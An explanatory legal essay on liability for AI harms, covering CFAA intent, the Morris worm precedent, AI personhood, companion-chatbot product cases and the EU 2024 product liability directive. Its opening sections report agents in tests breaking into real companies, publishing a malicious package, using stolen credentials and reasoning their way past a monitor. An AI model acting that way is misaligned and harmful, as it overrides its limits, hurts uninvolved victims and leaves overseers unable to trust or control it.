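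Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real in all four runs, but continued each time. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. It then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. A later search found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

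In July, Anthropic considered these events closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which it thought had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had shown recklessness and biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also said that it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

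In another case, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had attacked a real website in tests by the same contractor, after instructions that also ruled out internet access. In separate tests, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access. Their instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. The institute found 19 unsanctioned events, two caused by an OpenAI model and the rest by another developer's models. Axios reports that Meta's models have also broken into real systems during testing.

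### A crime without a culprit

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly did what these agents did would have committed a crime. But the CFAA, the anti-hacking law in Amazon's case, covers only intentional access. No court has yet considered how to find intent when a program causes the intrusion, according to law firms cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

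On the Ninth Circuit's reading of the law, the model cannot be a defendant. The testers intended a break-in, but only into a practice machine. That leaves the company, whose intent ordinarily comes from its staff. American courts sometimes convict a company by adding together what different employees knew. One OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp what that meant. Adding up what they all knew might show that OpenAI was aware of a risk, but it would not show that anyone there wanted to enter Hugging Face.

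Victims who sue face a similar difficulty, because civil claims under the CFAA and claims for trespass to chattels require the same intent. Negligence claims don't require intent, but American courts often refuse them between strangers when the loss is purely financial, and most of the cost of a break-in is staff time spent cleaning up. In Britain, the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and asks whether it should be an offence to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently.

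### The Morris worm

The closest precedent is almost as old as the CFAA. On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He wanted it to spread unnoticed. To keep it from filling up a machine, he made it check for an existing copy first. But an administrator could have blocked it by making every machine falsely report one, so Morris had the program copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often it would try the same machines, and thousands of them slowed down or crashed.

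Morris argued on appeal that he had never intended any damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the court held that the statute did not require such intent, because "intentionally" applied only to the access. Morris had meant his program to enter computers he had no right to use, and his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050 stood.

Morris's program also found its own targets, and he could not have named most of them. A machine picking the victim therefore does not by itself explain the trouble with the 2026 cases. Morris intended to enter other people's computers in general, while OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their agents away from outside computers. Under the ruling, prosecutors do not have to prove intent to do damage, which makes the intent to enter even more important.

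The ruling would cover somebody who told an AI agent to break into whatever it could find online. A harder case is a tester who learns that agents are reaching outside systems, then restarts the test without blocking that access. Most people would call that reckless. The CFAA punishes reckless damage in some circumstances, but only when it follows an intentional entry.

### Judging conduct without looking for a mind

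One response is to stop looking for the machine's intent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out that the law often doesn't depend on a person's actual state of mind. It presumes that people intend the obvious results of their acts, and it holds careless people to the standard of a reasonable person whatever they were thinking. Ayres and Balkin would apply both rules to AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. The people who design and use it would have to take reasonable care, even where the law would require proof that a human who did the same thing acted knowingly or on purpose.

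They justify this by arguing that tests of actual intent exist mainly to protect human freedom. Someone who could go to prison for an innocent mistake may stay silent or do nothing, but a program has no liberty to lose and does not become timid. When a chatbot invents an accusation, they would ask whether its designers were careful rather than what the model knew.

Anthropic's experience supports the proposal. The company first relied on what Mythos 5 had written about being in a simulation, but later decided that this was a poor guide to what the model believed. A court trying to establish the model's real belief would have the same trouble, with less access. An objective test avoids this problem. Anthropic had already applied one in its July report, which said that a human participant who went to the same lengths as Mythos 5 would probably have realized that the exercise had become real.

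The argument about freedom is less convincing for the humans. Liability does not frighten a program, but it might deter the people who run safety tests, and without those tests nobody would know what the models can do. This is a good reason to use the objective standard for compensation and be much more cautious about using it to convict people of hacking.

As a test of care, the standard gives a fairly clear answer for Anthropic, which accepts that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI had tested its barriers, and the agents got through by exploiting flaws that nobody knew about. A claimant would do better to attack the monitoring. OpenAI ran software that reads agents' reasoning on most of its internal coding agents but not on these tests, and it says its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in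 at Hugging Face. (That may be flattering, since the company has improved its monitoring since July.)

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take a similar route but go further into criminal law. They call an AI agent a phantom because it affects the world but cannot be held legally responsible. They would keep it that way and attribute the agent's conduct to the people and companies behind it. For crimes, they would rely on recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The guilty act is then a person's decision to deploy the system.

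Recklessness requires actual awareness of the risk, so evidence about how AI agents behave matters. Gervais and Nay ran 50 trials in which an agent's attempts kept failing, and the agent never drifted from its assigned goal. They conclude that companies can no longer easily claim to be surprised by such persistence. But the conditions were artificial, and an AI assistant designed and ran much of the experiment. The incidents of 2026 are much better evidence, and every large developer now knows about them. A company that repeated OpenAI's mistake in 2027 would be in a far weaker legal position than OpenAI was.

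Even so, proving recklessness is not enough under a statute that requires intentional access. Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures create endangerment offences, which would punish releasing a badly controlled system whether or not harm followed. They want these offences written narrowly and think criminal law should remain a last resort.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) calls such cases "autonomous drift" and compares them to an employee's frolic, or private errand. Taken literally, the comparison would free OpenAI from liability. But the agents were closer to an overzealous salesman than to a driver who takes the company van to the beach, because they were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, using means it had not foreseen.

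### What AB 316 leaves to prove

California's AB 316 removes only the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which that argument had succeeded. As an example of an attempt, it cites Air Canada's supposed claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

Business groups objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. But the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), preserves every other defence and allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The claimant must still prove each element of the claim, which in a negligence case means a duty of care, a failure to meet it, and a loss caused by that failure.

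The foreseeability defence could bring back much of what the statute removes. The statute stops a developer from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but the developer can still use nearly the same evidence to argue that no careful developer would have expected an agent to do this. That argument has been less believable since July 2026.

Shared fault would matter in a case like Anthropic's, which involved a contractor's test environment and victims with weak security. Suppose a break-in costs a victim $2 million, and a jury puts 60% of the blame on the developer, 30% on the contractor and 10% on the victim. In California the victim could collect $1.8 million from either defendant, because each defendant who shares the blame for a financial loss is liable for all of it except the victim's own share. If the developer paid the full amount, it would have to seek $600,000 from the contractor.

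AB 316 covers only claims by injured parties, so prosecutors can't use it. In a civil hacking claim, the claimant must still prove intent. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted, which seems right. It bars a bad defense before any court can accept it, but it doesn't otherwise strengthen a weak claim.

### Bills that would make developers pay

Members of Congress responded to the incidents with several proposals, none of which is law yet. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that negotiators discussed in September making technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products, with a role for the federal courts. Under the draft, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to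 Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) notes that the draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on the draft's wording, those laws might include AB 316.

A duty of care that an official enforces does not by itself pay for a victim's repairs, but two House proposals come closer to doing so. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). On November 19, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require incident reports and safety frameworks, impose civil penalties, and leave states free to adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would also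 make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

This last provision addresses the break-ins most directly, because they were "unintended". Its reach will depend on whether claimants must still prove carelessness. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Under negligence, a careful developer would pay nothing for a break-in that happened anyway, and the loss would stay with a stranger who gained nothing from the test. Strict liability would move that loss to the developer.

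Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the incentive. The company found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. If each did $1 million of damage (an invented figure), the average harm would be about $21 a run. A developer that had to pay for all of it would have reason to spend $10 a run on better isolation, and no judge would need to decide whether that isolation was reasonable.

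The incentive works only if victims find out. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. If victims discover only one break-in in four, the developer's expected bill falls from $21 a run to about $5, and the $10 precaution no longer pays for itself. Liability can also discourage a company from searching its own records, which Anthropic did voluntarily. The reporting duty in the SAFE AI Act outline is therefore as important as the liability, provided the penalty for hiding an incident exceeds the cost of admitting it.

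In these tests, the developer was also the user or had arranged for someone else to run them. After release, the developer and the user are different parties. If an ordinary customer asks an agent to find a missing invoice and it breaks into a supplier's computer, the developer was much better placed than the customer to prevent the break-in. OpenAI found that its normal product settings can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But if a user downloads an open model and removes its safeguards, the user has made the dangerous choice and should bear at least part of the loss.

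### Duties without personhood

The remaining responses make the AI itself answerable in some way. The mildest is *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that developers build AI agents to obey the law, and that the law treat these agents as having duties even though they have no rights and are not legal persons. A hacking statute could then apply to an AI agent's conduct without treating the agent as a defendant. If the agent broke the statute, somebody else would face the consequences, such as a ban on deploying the model.

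Giving AI agents legal duties fills a gap. At present it is awkward even to call the Hugging Face break-in illegal, since there may be no person who broke the law. Once an agent has duties, a regulator can test whether it complies before release, and its developer has a standard to train it to meet.

The incidents also show how an agent could know a rule and still break it. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would not be acceptable. It then decided that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. A duty not to attack real companies is of little use if the agent can convince itself that they are fake. The duty would also have to cover what an agent does when in doubt, for example by requiring it to treat a system as real and off limits unless its instructions clearly put that system in scope.

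Opus 4.7 might have done better under such a rule. It knew its target was real but assumed the target was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of its run with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

### Slaves' funds, arrested ships and companies

Legal personhood would go further by letting an AI own money and be sued for it. Supporters can cite several old arrangements in which the law held something other than a free human being responsible for harm.

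A Roman slave could not own property, but a master could let a slave manage a fund, the *peculium*. Outsiders who made contracts with the slave could generally sue the master only up to the value of the fund. A modern equivalent would give an AI agent a bank balance that its owner tops up and creditors can claim. But a break-in is a wrong, not a contract, and for wrongs Roman law let the master either pay for the damage or hand over the slave. A developer that could settle a claim by handing over one copy of a model would lose little. The comparison also leaves out that slaves could suffer and could hope to buy their freedom, which made Roman slavery cruel and, from a master's point of view, effective.

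Maritime law allows a claimant to sue a ship, and a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim, even if the owner is unknown or abroad. In *The Palmyra* (1827), the US Supreme Court held that the government could seek forfeiture of a ship accused of piracy without first convicting a person, since the law treated the ship as the offender. This works because there is only one ship, it is valuable, and taking it hurts the owner. An AI model can exist in thousands of copies, so seizing one achieves nothing. Seizing all of them would hurt the developer, but a court would struggle to pay the claim by selling a model that breaks into computers.

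Companies are the most familiar artificial persons. In an abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. These people can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced under the law. An AI agent, by contrast, acts directly but has no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human holds the responsible position. Making the agent a legal person would not fill that position.

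The best-known objection to AI personhood comes from Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who argue in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that it would let humans shield themselves by assigning risky activity and the blame for it to an entity with little to lose. (Gervais and Nay list the article among the arguments for personhood, but its conclusion is against personhood.) Suppose a developer sets up an AI person with $100,000 and it does $5 million of damage. The victims recover at most 2% of their losses, and the developer sets up another AI person.

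Something like this happened with an ordinary artificial person, the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to steady the price of tin. It collapsed in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states, and in 1989 Britain's highest court held that the debts belonged to the council alone. The members eventually paid part of the money in a settlement.

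A legislature could prevent this by requiring each AI person to carry enough insurance, or by keeping the developer liable as well. Either would protect victims, but a law can require a developer to insure its agents without making the agents persons, and personhood adds very little once the humans are properly liable.

Two American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. An Idaho law of 2022 denies it to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions, but a 2024 law forbids its public bodies to grant or recognise personhood in AI. Neither law prevents a legislature from placing duties on developers. Both may also be easier to get around than they look. Gervais and Nay note that the law in several states allows an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human supervision.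 The company would be the legal person, and would already provide the liability shield that Bryson and colleagues worry about.

### What a penalty on an AI could deter

A fine deters people who expect it, want to keep their money and can connect the payment with what they did. A model whose weights were frozen at release does not learn from a later fine, and any money in its name would have come from someone else.

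AI agents do respond to incentives. The OpenAI agents kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected a stricter scoring rule than the one that existed, so they were acting on an imagined reward. A model whose training had heavily penalised unauthorised entry would probably have behaved differently. Tests of newer Claude models suggest this. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the difference, though it is cautious about how well a replica predicts behaviour on the real internet.

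If training penalises only the break-ins that monitors catch, a model may learn to avoid being caught. In follow-up questioning, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when investigators told it that no outside observer would see the answers. Its reasoning also misled a monitoring program into treating the environment as simulated, so the program would have missed the incident. Human offenders also hide evidence, but the process that punishes them does not usually shape their habits.

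The most drastic penalty would be to withdraw the model. OpenAI quarantined the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, paused some training, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company describes the cost and delay as significant, and its managers can foresee them the next time they decide how closely to watch a test.

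## A companion chatbot as a product in Garcia v. Character Technologies

Product liability, unlike hacking law, does not require intent. If a claimant shows that a product was defective and caused harm, the company that made it has to pay. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let a mother bring such a claim against the developer of a chatbot app after her teenage son died.

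### Three kinds of defect

American product liability law changed as products changed. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes how nineteenth-century courts usually let only the direct buyer sue a maker. Courts abandoned that rule after the car arrived, because a badly made car could injure drivers and pedestrians who had never dealt with the manufacturer. Mass production then led courts to adopt strict liability for defective products.

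Strict liability is simplest to apply to manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design. The standard example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. The maker is best placed to test its bottles, and the injured customer could hardly prove what went wrong in the factory.

A product has a design defect when the design itself is too dangerous, so every item has the same fault. Courts once asked mainly whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most now use some form of risk-utility test, which weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. An influential 1998 summary of the law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, also requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk and kept the benefits. Few courts have adopted that requirement in full, but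 a safer alternative is still the most persuasive evidence a claimant can offer.

A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger that isn't obvious. As with design defects, courts ask what a reasonable maker would have done. So for design and warnings, the two kinds of defect that matter most for AI, "strict" liability is often close to negligence.

### A mother's claim

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which users talk to "Characters", chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. People often call such programs companion chatbots, because they offer company more than help with tasks. Sewell Setzer III started using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. According to the complaint, he became dependent on it within a few months and believed the Characters were real. His parents saw that he was withdrawn and took him to a therapist, who did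 not know about the app and suspected social media. Setzer died by suicide in February 2024.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over her son's death. Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true when ruling on the motions to dismiss, so no court has found that the app caused his death.

Some of the allegations concerned what the Characters wrote, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Others concerned the app's design. The app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report a problem, and did not let users exclude indecent content. The Characters stuttered and wrote "uhm" like people, and many insisted they were real when asked.

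Character Technologies replied that its app was a service. Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. One court had refused to treat a video game as a product when a mother claimed that the game had inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida court had held that Lyft's app was a product when a pedestrian claimed that it had distracted the driver who hit him, because that complaint was about how the app worked. Conway drew the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product where the claims arise from defects in the app but not where they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app".

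The judge let most of the claims continue, including negligence and failure to warn. The failure-to-warn claim could proceed because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. Google also remained a defendant, as a possible component maker, because Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and could not have run without Google's computing services.

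Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal, and the parties settled in early 2026. scenarica's *The Warning Label*, a newsletter article, describes the settlement as part of a package covering cases in four states. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written by lawyers who defend companies, treats product status as still open.

### Design and speech

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech barred every claim, because users have a right to receive the Characters' output. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a court had once let a beer seller assert those of its young male customers. But she found the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

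The company argued that talking to a Character resembles playing video games and using social media, which both have First Amendment protection. Conway replied that what matters is how they are alike. The comparison between cars and ferocious animals failed for the same reason. Games are protected because they communicate ideas. She cited Justice Barrett's question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) about whether any human has made an expressive choice if a platform leaves it to an AI to remove "hateful" posts. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, so the company could try again with better arguments.

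The judge's distinction between design and ideas is open to a serious objection. A Character seems human mainly because of the words it produces, so a court that penalises a human manner is penalising some of those words. The reader's right to receive them also may not depend on whether anyone meant them.

One reply is that many safety features don't change what the chatbot says. An age check changes who can use the app, and a reporting button lets users complain. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* quotes a court that used this distinction against Meta, holding that *Moody* had not decided whether companies can be liable for harm from design features. Meta expects to win on appeal. If courts keep the distinction, a claim that Character.AI should have checked ages will be much safer than a claim that a Character should have been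 less affectionate.

### ChatGPT in the courts

The later cases have not settled whether ChatGPT is a product. The February order in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) only coordinates 12 lawsuits against OpenAI. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) says the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the motion for coordination described eight of the cases, five of them over deaths, including those of a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old.

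In April, a federal judge let another case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, go ahead without deciding whether the technology at issue is a product. Courthouse News reports that OpenAI had argued only that the case was too similar to one in a state court. According to the plaintiff's law firm, Hagens Berman, the judge remarked that federal courts often handle product liability questions about new technology.

OpenAI has since asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product and that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow answered that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

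Plaintiffs may not need a court to classify a chatbot as a product. In March 2026, a California jury found against Meta and YouTube in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case about features that kept a young woman on social media. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out that the jury found negligence and that the court had declined to extend product liability to the platforms, though the law firm Epstein Becker Green describes the verdict as product liability logic applied to algorithms. The award was $6 million, half of it punitive, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*.

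Eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, also announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations resemble the states' earlier claims against Meta.

### Bills that would settle the label

A legislature can simply declare that chatbots are products, much as the European Union has done for software. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on October 5, 2026, would expressly allow product liability claims over chatbots and make their providers strictly liable. It would also regulate their content and their use of personal data. A committee approved the bill on October 19 and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. (EPIC, a privacy group, helped to write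 the model bill on which supporters say A5607 is based.)

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let people sue under federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. In October 2026, several senators from both parties took a different approach and proposed making makers and users civilly and criminally liable when somebody misuses an advanced model (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

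Declaring a chatbot a product would settle whether it is a service, but the claimant would normally still have to prove a defect, which is often harder.

### A company that can respond

The product comparison works better than the comparisons with people for two of the three troublesome traits, because the developer pays the penalty and makes the correction. If Character Technologies adds an age check, it applies to every user, whether or not the model remembers anything.

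Sharkey argues that courts should look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most easily. For a companion app, that party is usually the developer. A parent can protect one child, and only after discovering the risk, while the developer has records from millions of conversations.

Critics worry that liability could hinder innovation. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman predicted that Conway's ruling would encourage more suits, which he thought might ultimately fail or might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Sharkey sees liability as a way to manage a new technology before regulators know enough to write good rules. Lawsuits reveal information about risks, as they have with medicines, and the threat of suits gives makers a reason to keep testing after release.

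The risk-utility test also gives the industry some protection, because a product's benefits count in its favour. The cost of litigation is a better reason for concern, since a small developer can win every case and still be ruined by legal fees. Sharkey's argument about information is also weakened because *Garcia* settled before a trial could test the evidence in public, so regulators learned less from it than they would have from a judgment.

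### When a false answer is a defect

Product law is harder to apply to confident fabrication. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, people became severely ill after using a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what to eat. The Ninth Circuit rejected their product liability claims against the publisher because the book's contents were thought and expression. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them almost like instruments. Sharkey mentions a person who was hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom, and asks whether the system's answer was more like the chart or the book.

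Under Conway's distinction, a false answer seems closer to the contents of a book than to a product defect, since it is information inside the app. A claimant would have to trace the falsehood to a design choice, such as the developer's decision about how strongly training rewards guessing over admitting ignorance, or whether the assistant must look up certain facts. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

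It is also unclear what kind of defect a fabrication would be. Herbosch counts most bad outputs as design defects. But when a model answers a question correctly 999 times and wrongly once, the error looks more like a manufacturing defect, such as one cracked bottle from a factory. The reasons for strict liability also apply, since the developer can test the model and spread the loss, and the user cannot prove what went wrong inside it. However, no specification lists the correct answer to every question, so courts have no equivalent of the bottle's blueprint and will probably apply the tests for design defects.

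The older design test, based on consumers' expectations, may not help plaintiffs for long, because a developer could lower those expectations by advertising its product's faults. The plaintiffs in *Raine*, one of the California cases, argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). That argument is stronger when a chatbot encourages self-harm than when it invents facts, a fault most users have now heard about. OpenAI has answered complaints about medical advice by pointing to warnings in its terms of service against relying on ChatGPT alone, scenarica reports.

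Under the risk-utility test, a claimant must show more than a known error rate. They must also say what the developer should have built instead, and a rival's product is one possible answer. On the AA-Omniscience test, Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 12 fewer false answers per hundred questions than Claude Opus 5.5, but also about 7 fewer correct ones. Gemini is the better design if the harm from a false answer is more than about 60% of the benefit from a correct one. That is surely true for questions about drug doses but perhaps not for pub quiz questions, and each company sells the same model for both uses.

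The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) raises another problem, that alternative-design tests fit poorly when nobody can trace an output to specific programming. This is less of an obstacle than it appears, because an expert could run the same conversation a thousand times with a proposed safeguard and a thousand times without it, then compare the results. But the claimant would need access to the version that caused the harm, so developers would have to keep old versions.

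### The price of a safeguard

Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant answers 10 million questions a year about medicines. One answer in 1,000 gives a wrong dose, one wrong dose in 500 puts somebody in hospital, and each hospital stay costs $20,000. The errors cause 20 hospital stays a year, or $400,000 of harm. Software that checks every dose against a drug database would cost one cent an answer, or $100,000 a year. It would catch 80% of the errors and prevent $320,000 of harm, so a design without it looks defective.

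But the checker would block some correct answers too. If it blocks 2% of them, about 200,000 people a year have to ask a pharmacist instead. If we value that inconvenience at $1 per person, the total cost rises to $300,000 and the safeguard is still just worth having. At $1.20 per person, the total is $340,000 and it isn't. A jury would have to put a value on a small inconvenience with little evidence, and the verdict could depend on that value.

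Even with the checker, four people a year would go to hospital. Under the risk-utility test they would probably recover nothing, because the design was reasonable. If courts treated a wrong dose like a cracked bottle, the developer would owe them $80,000, which is less than one cent per answer. This is a good argument for strict liability where errors are rare and serious and the developer can easily spread the cost.

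### Changes after the sale

Product liability law developed for goods that were finished when they left the factory. Sharkey describes a California court that refused to apply it to social media, partly because the law presupposes that a product is "a static thing", whereas each user's experience was different. She thinks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini resemble off-the-shelf software, since every user starts with the same code. A model adapted to one law firm's past work would look more like a service.

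Memory features make that distinction harder to apply. Two people may start with identical assistants, but after a year of saved notes, the assistants can answer the same question quite differently. The developer neither wrote those notes nor tested the assistant with them. If one user's assistant then encourages a delusion, the developer can say that it never sold an assistant that does this.

Plaintiffs have found a sensible way around this. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, a suit over the death of a 23-year-old. The complaint combines a design claim with allegations about accumulated user data. Mondaq notes that plaintiffs present persistent memory as a design feature. On this view, the defect is the decision to store personal material and feed it back without adequate limits, and that decision was the same for every user. A developer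 can simulate months of conversation with a distressed user before release, even though it cannot test every history.

Users' instructions raise a similar problem. Character.AI let people create Characters by writing a name and description, though Garcia alleged that the results still depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. In the product liability case *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, the Supreme Court held that the maker of a turbine could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that someone else added later. Sharkey concludes that a developer may likewise be responsible for foreseeable changes, and that testing before release does not end its duties.

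The developer's updates can also introduce faults. The *Shamblin* complaint blames an upgrade to the GPT-4o model, which changed a product people were already using.

### An unlicensed lawyer in Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in Illinois on March 4, 2026, an insurer treats the same kind of system as the provider of a professional service. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, abusing the courts' procedures and practising law without a licence, based on what ChatGPT did for someone conducting a lawsuit without a lawyer. According to Epstein Becker Green, the complaint mentions that ChatGPT scored 297 on the bar examination and adds that no state has admitted it to practice. The case was still at an early stage in April.

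Courts ask whether a service provider took reasonable care, often by the standards of a profession. Strict liability does not apply, and Sharkey explains that this exemption protects people such as doctors and architects, who exercise judgment for each client. It is odd to extend it to a company whose software answers millions of people without a professional reviewing their questions. But a developer that convinces a court it sells a service may then have to explain why that service falls below the standard expected of a lawyer.

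Plaintiffs sometimes use both theories. The *Shamblin* complaint alleges that ChatGPT practised psychotherapy without a licence and was defectively designed. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over a schedule for reducing her medication, alleging that ChatGPT had in effect practised medicine (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Stanford Law School expects Nippon Life itself to base its case on design, as the plaintiffs did against Meta, partly to avoid Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for users' posts.

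The theories lead to different remedies. A product claim over legal advice requires a defect and harm, so a developer could respond by making the answers more reliable. A rule against unlicensed practice applies to good advice as well as bad, and a program cannot get a licence. A developer's surest way to comply would be to stop the program from giving answers tailored to a person's case, including the correct ones that people without lawyers rely on.

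## Software as a product under the European Union's 2024 directive

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and defines software, including AI systems, as a product. A directive requires the EU's 27 member states to put certain rules into their national law, in this case by December 9, 2026.

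The rules apply to products that first reach the EU market on or after December 9. The original text covered products launched after that date and left those launched before it under the 1985 law, so neither law would have applied to a product launched on the day itself. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May.

Assistants already on the market stay under the 1985 law, which left unclear whether software was a product. An ordinary update does not bring them under the new rules, which apply only to a new product or a "substantial modification". This broadly means a change in performance or purpose that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee and that increases the danger or changes its nature. Developers now release new models every few weeks, so the old law will probably not matter for long.

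### Who has to pay

The manufacturer is liable first, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. This applies whether the assistant runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and whether or not the user pays for it. The main exception is free, open-source software developed outside any business. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in the software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

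A company that puts its own name on a product also counts as its manufacturer. An airline that buys a chatbot and adds its logo could therefore be liable as if it had built the chatbot. If the underlying model was a defective component, its developer is liable too, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. The two companies can later dispute whether the model or the prompt caused the harm.

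When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, as many leading AI developers are, the injured person can also sue the importer or a representative the manufacturer has formally appointed. If neither exists in the EU, a company that stores and ships the product can be liable. These rules work for physical goods, but it is unclear who, if anyone, imports an assistant that runs on American servers and reaches users through a browser.

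No contract can limit what the manufacturer owes an injured person, so a clause like the $200 cap in Doctronic's terms would have no effect. But only human beings can claim, so Hugging Face, a company, could not have used these rules against OpenAI.

### The safety people may expect

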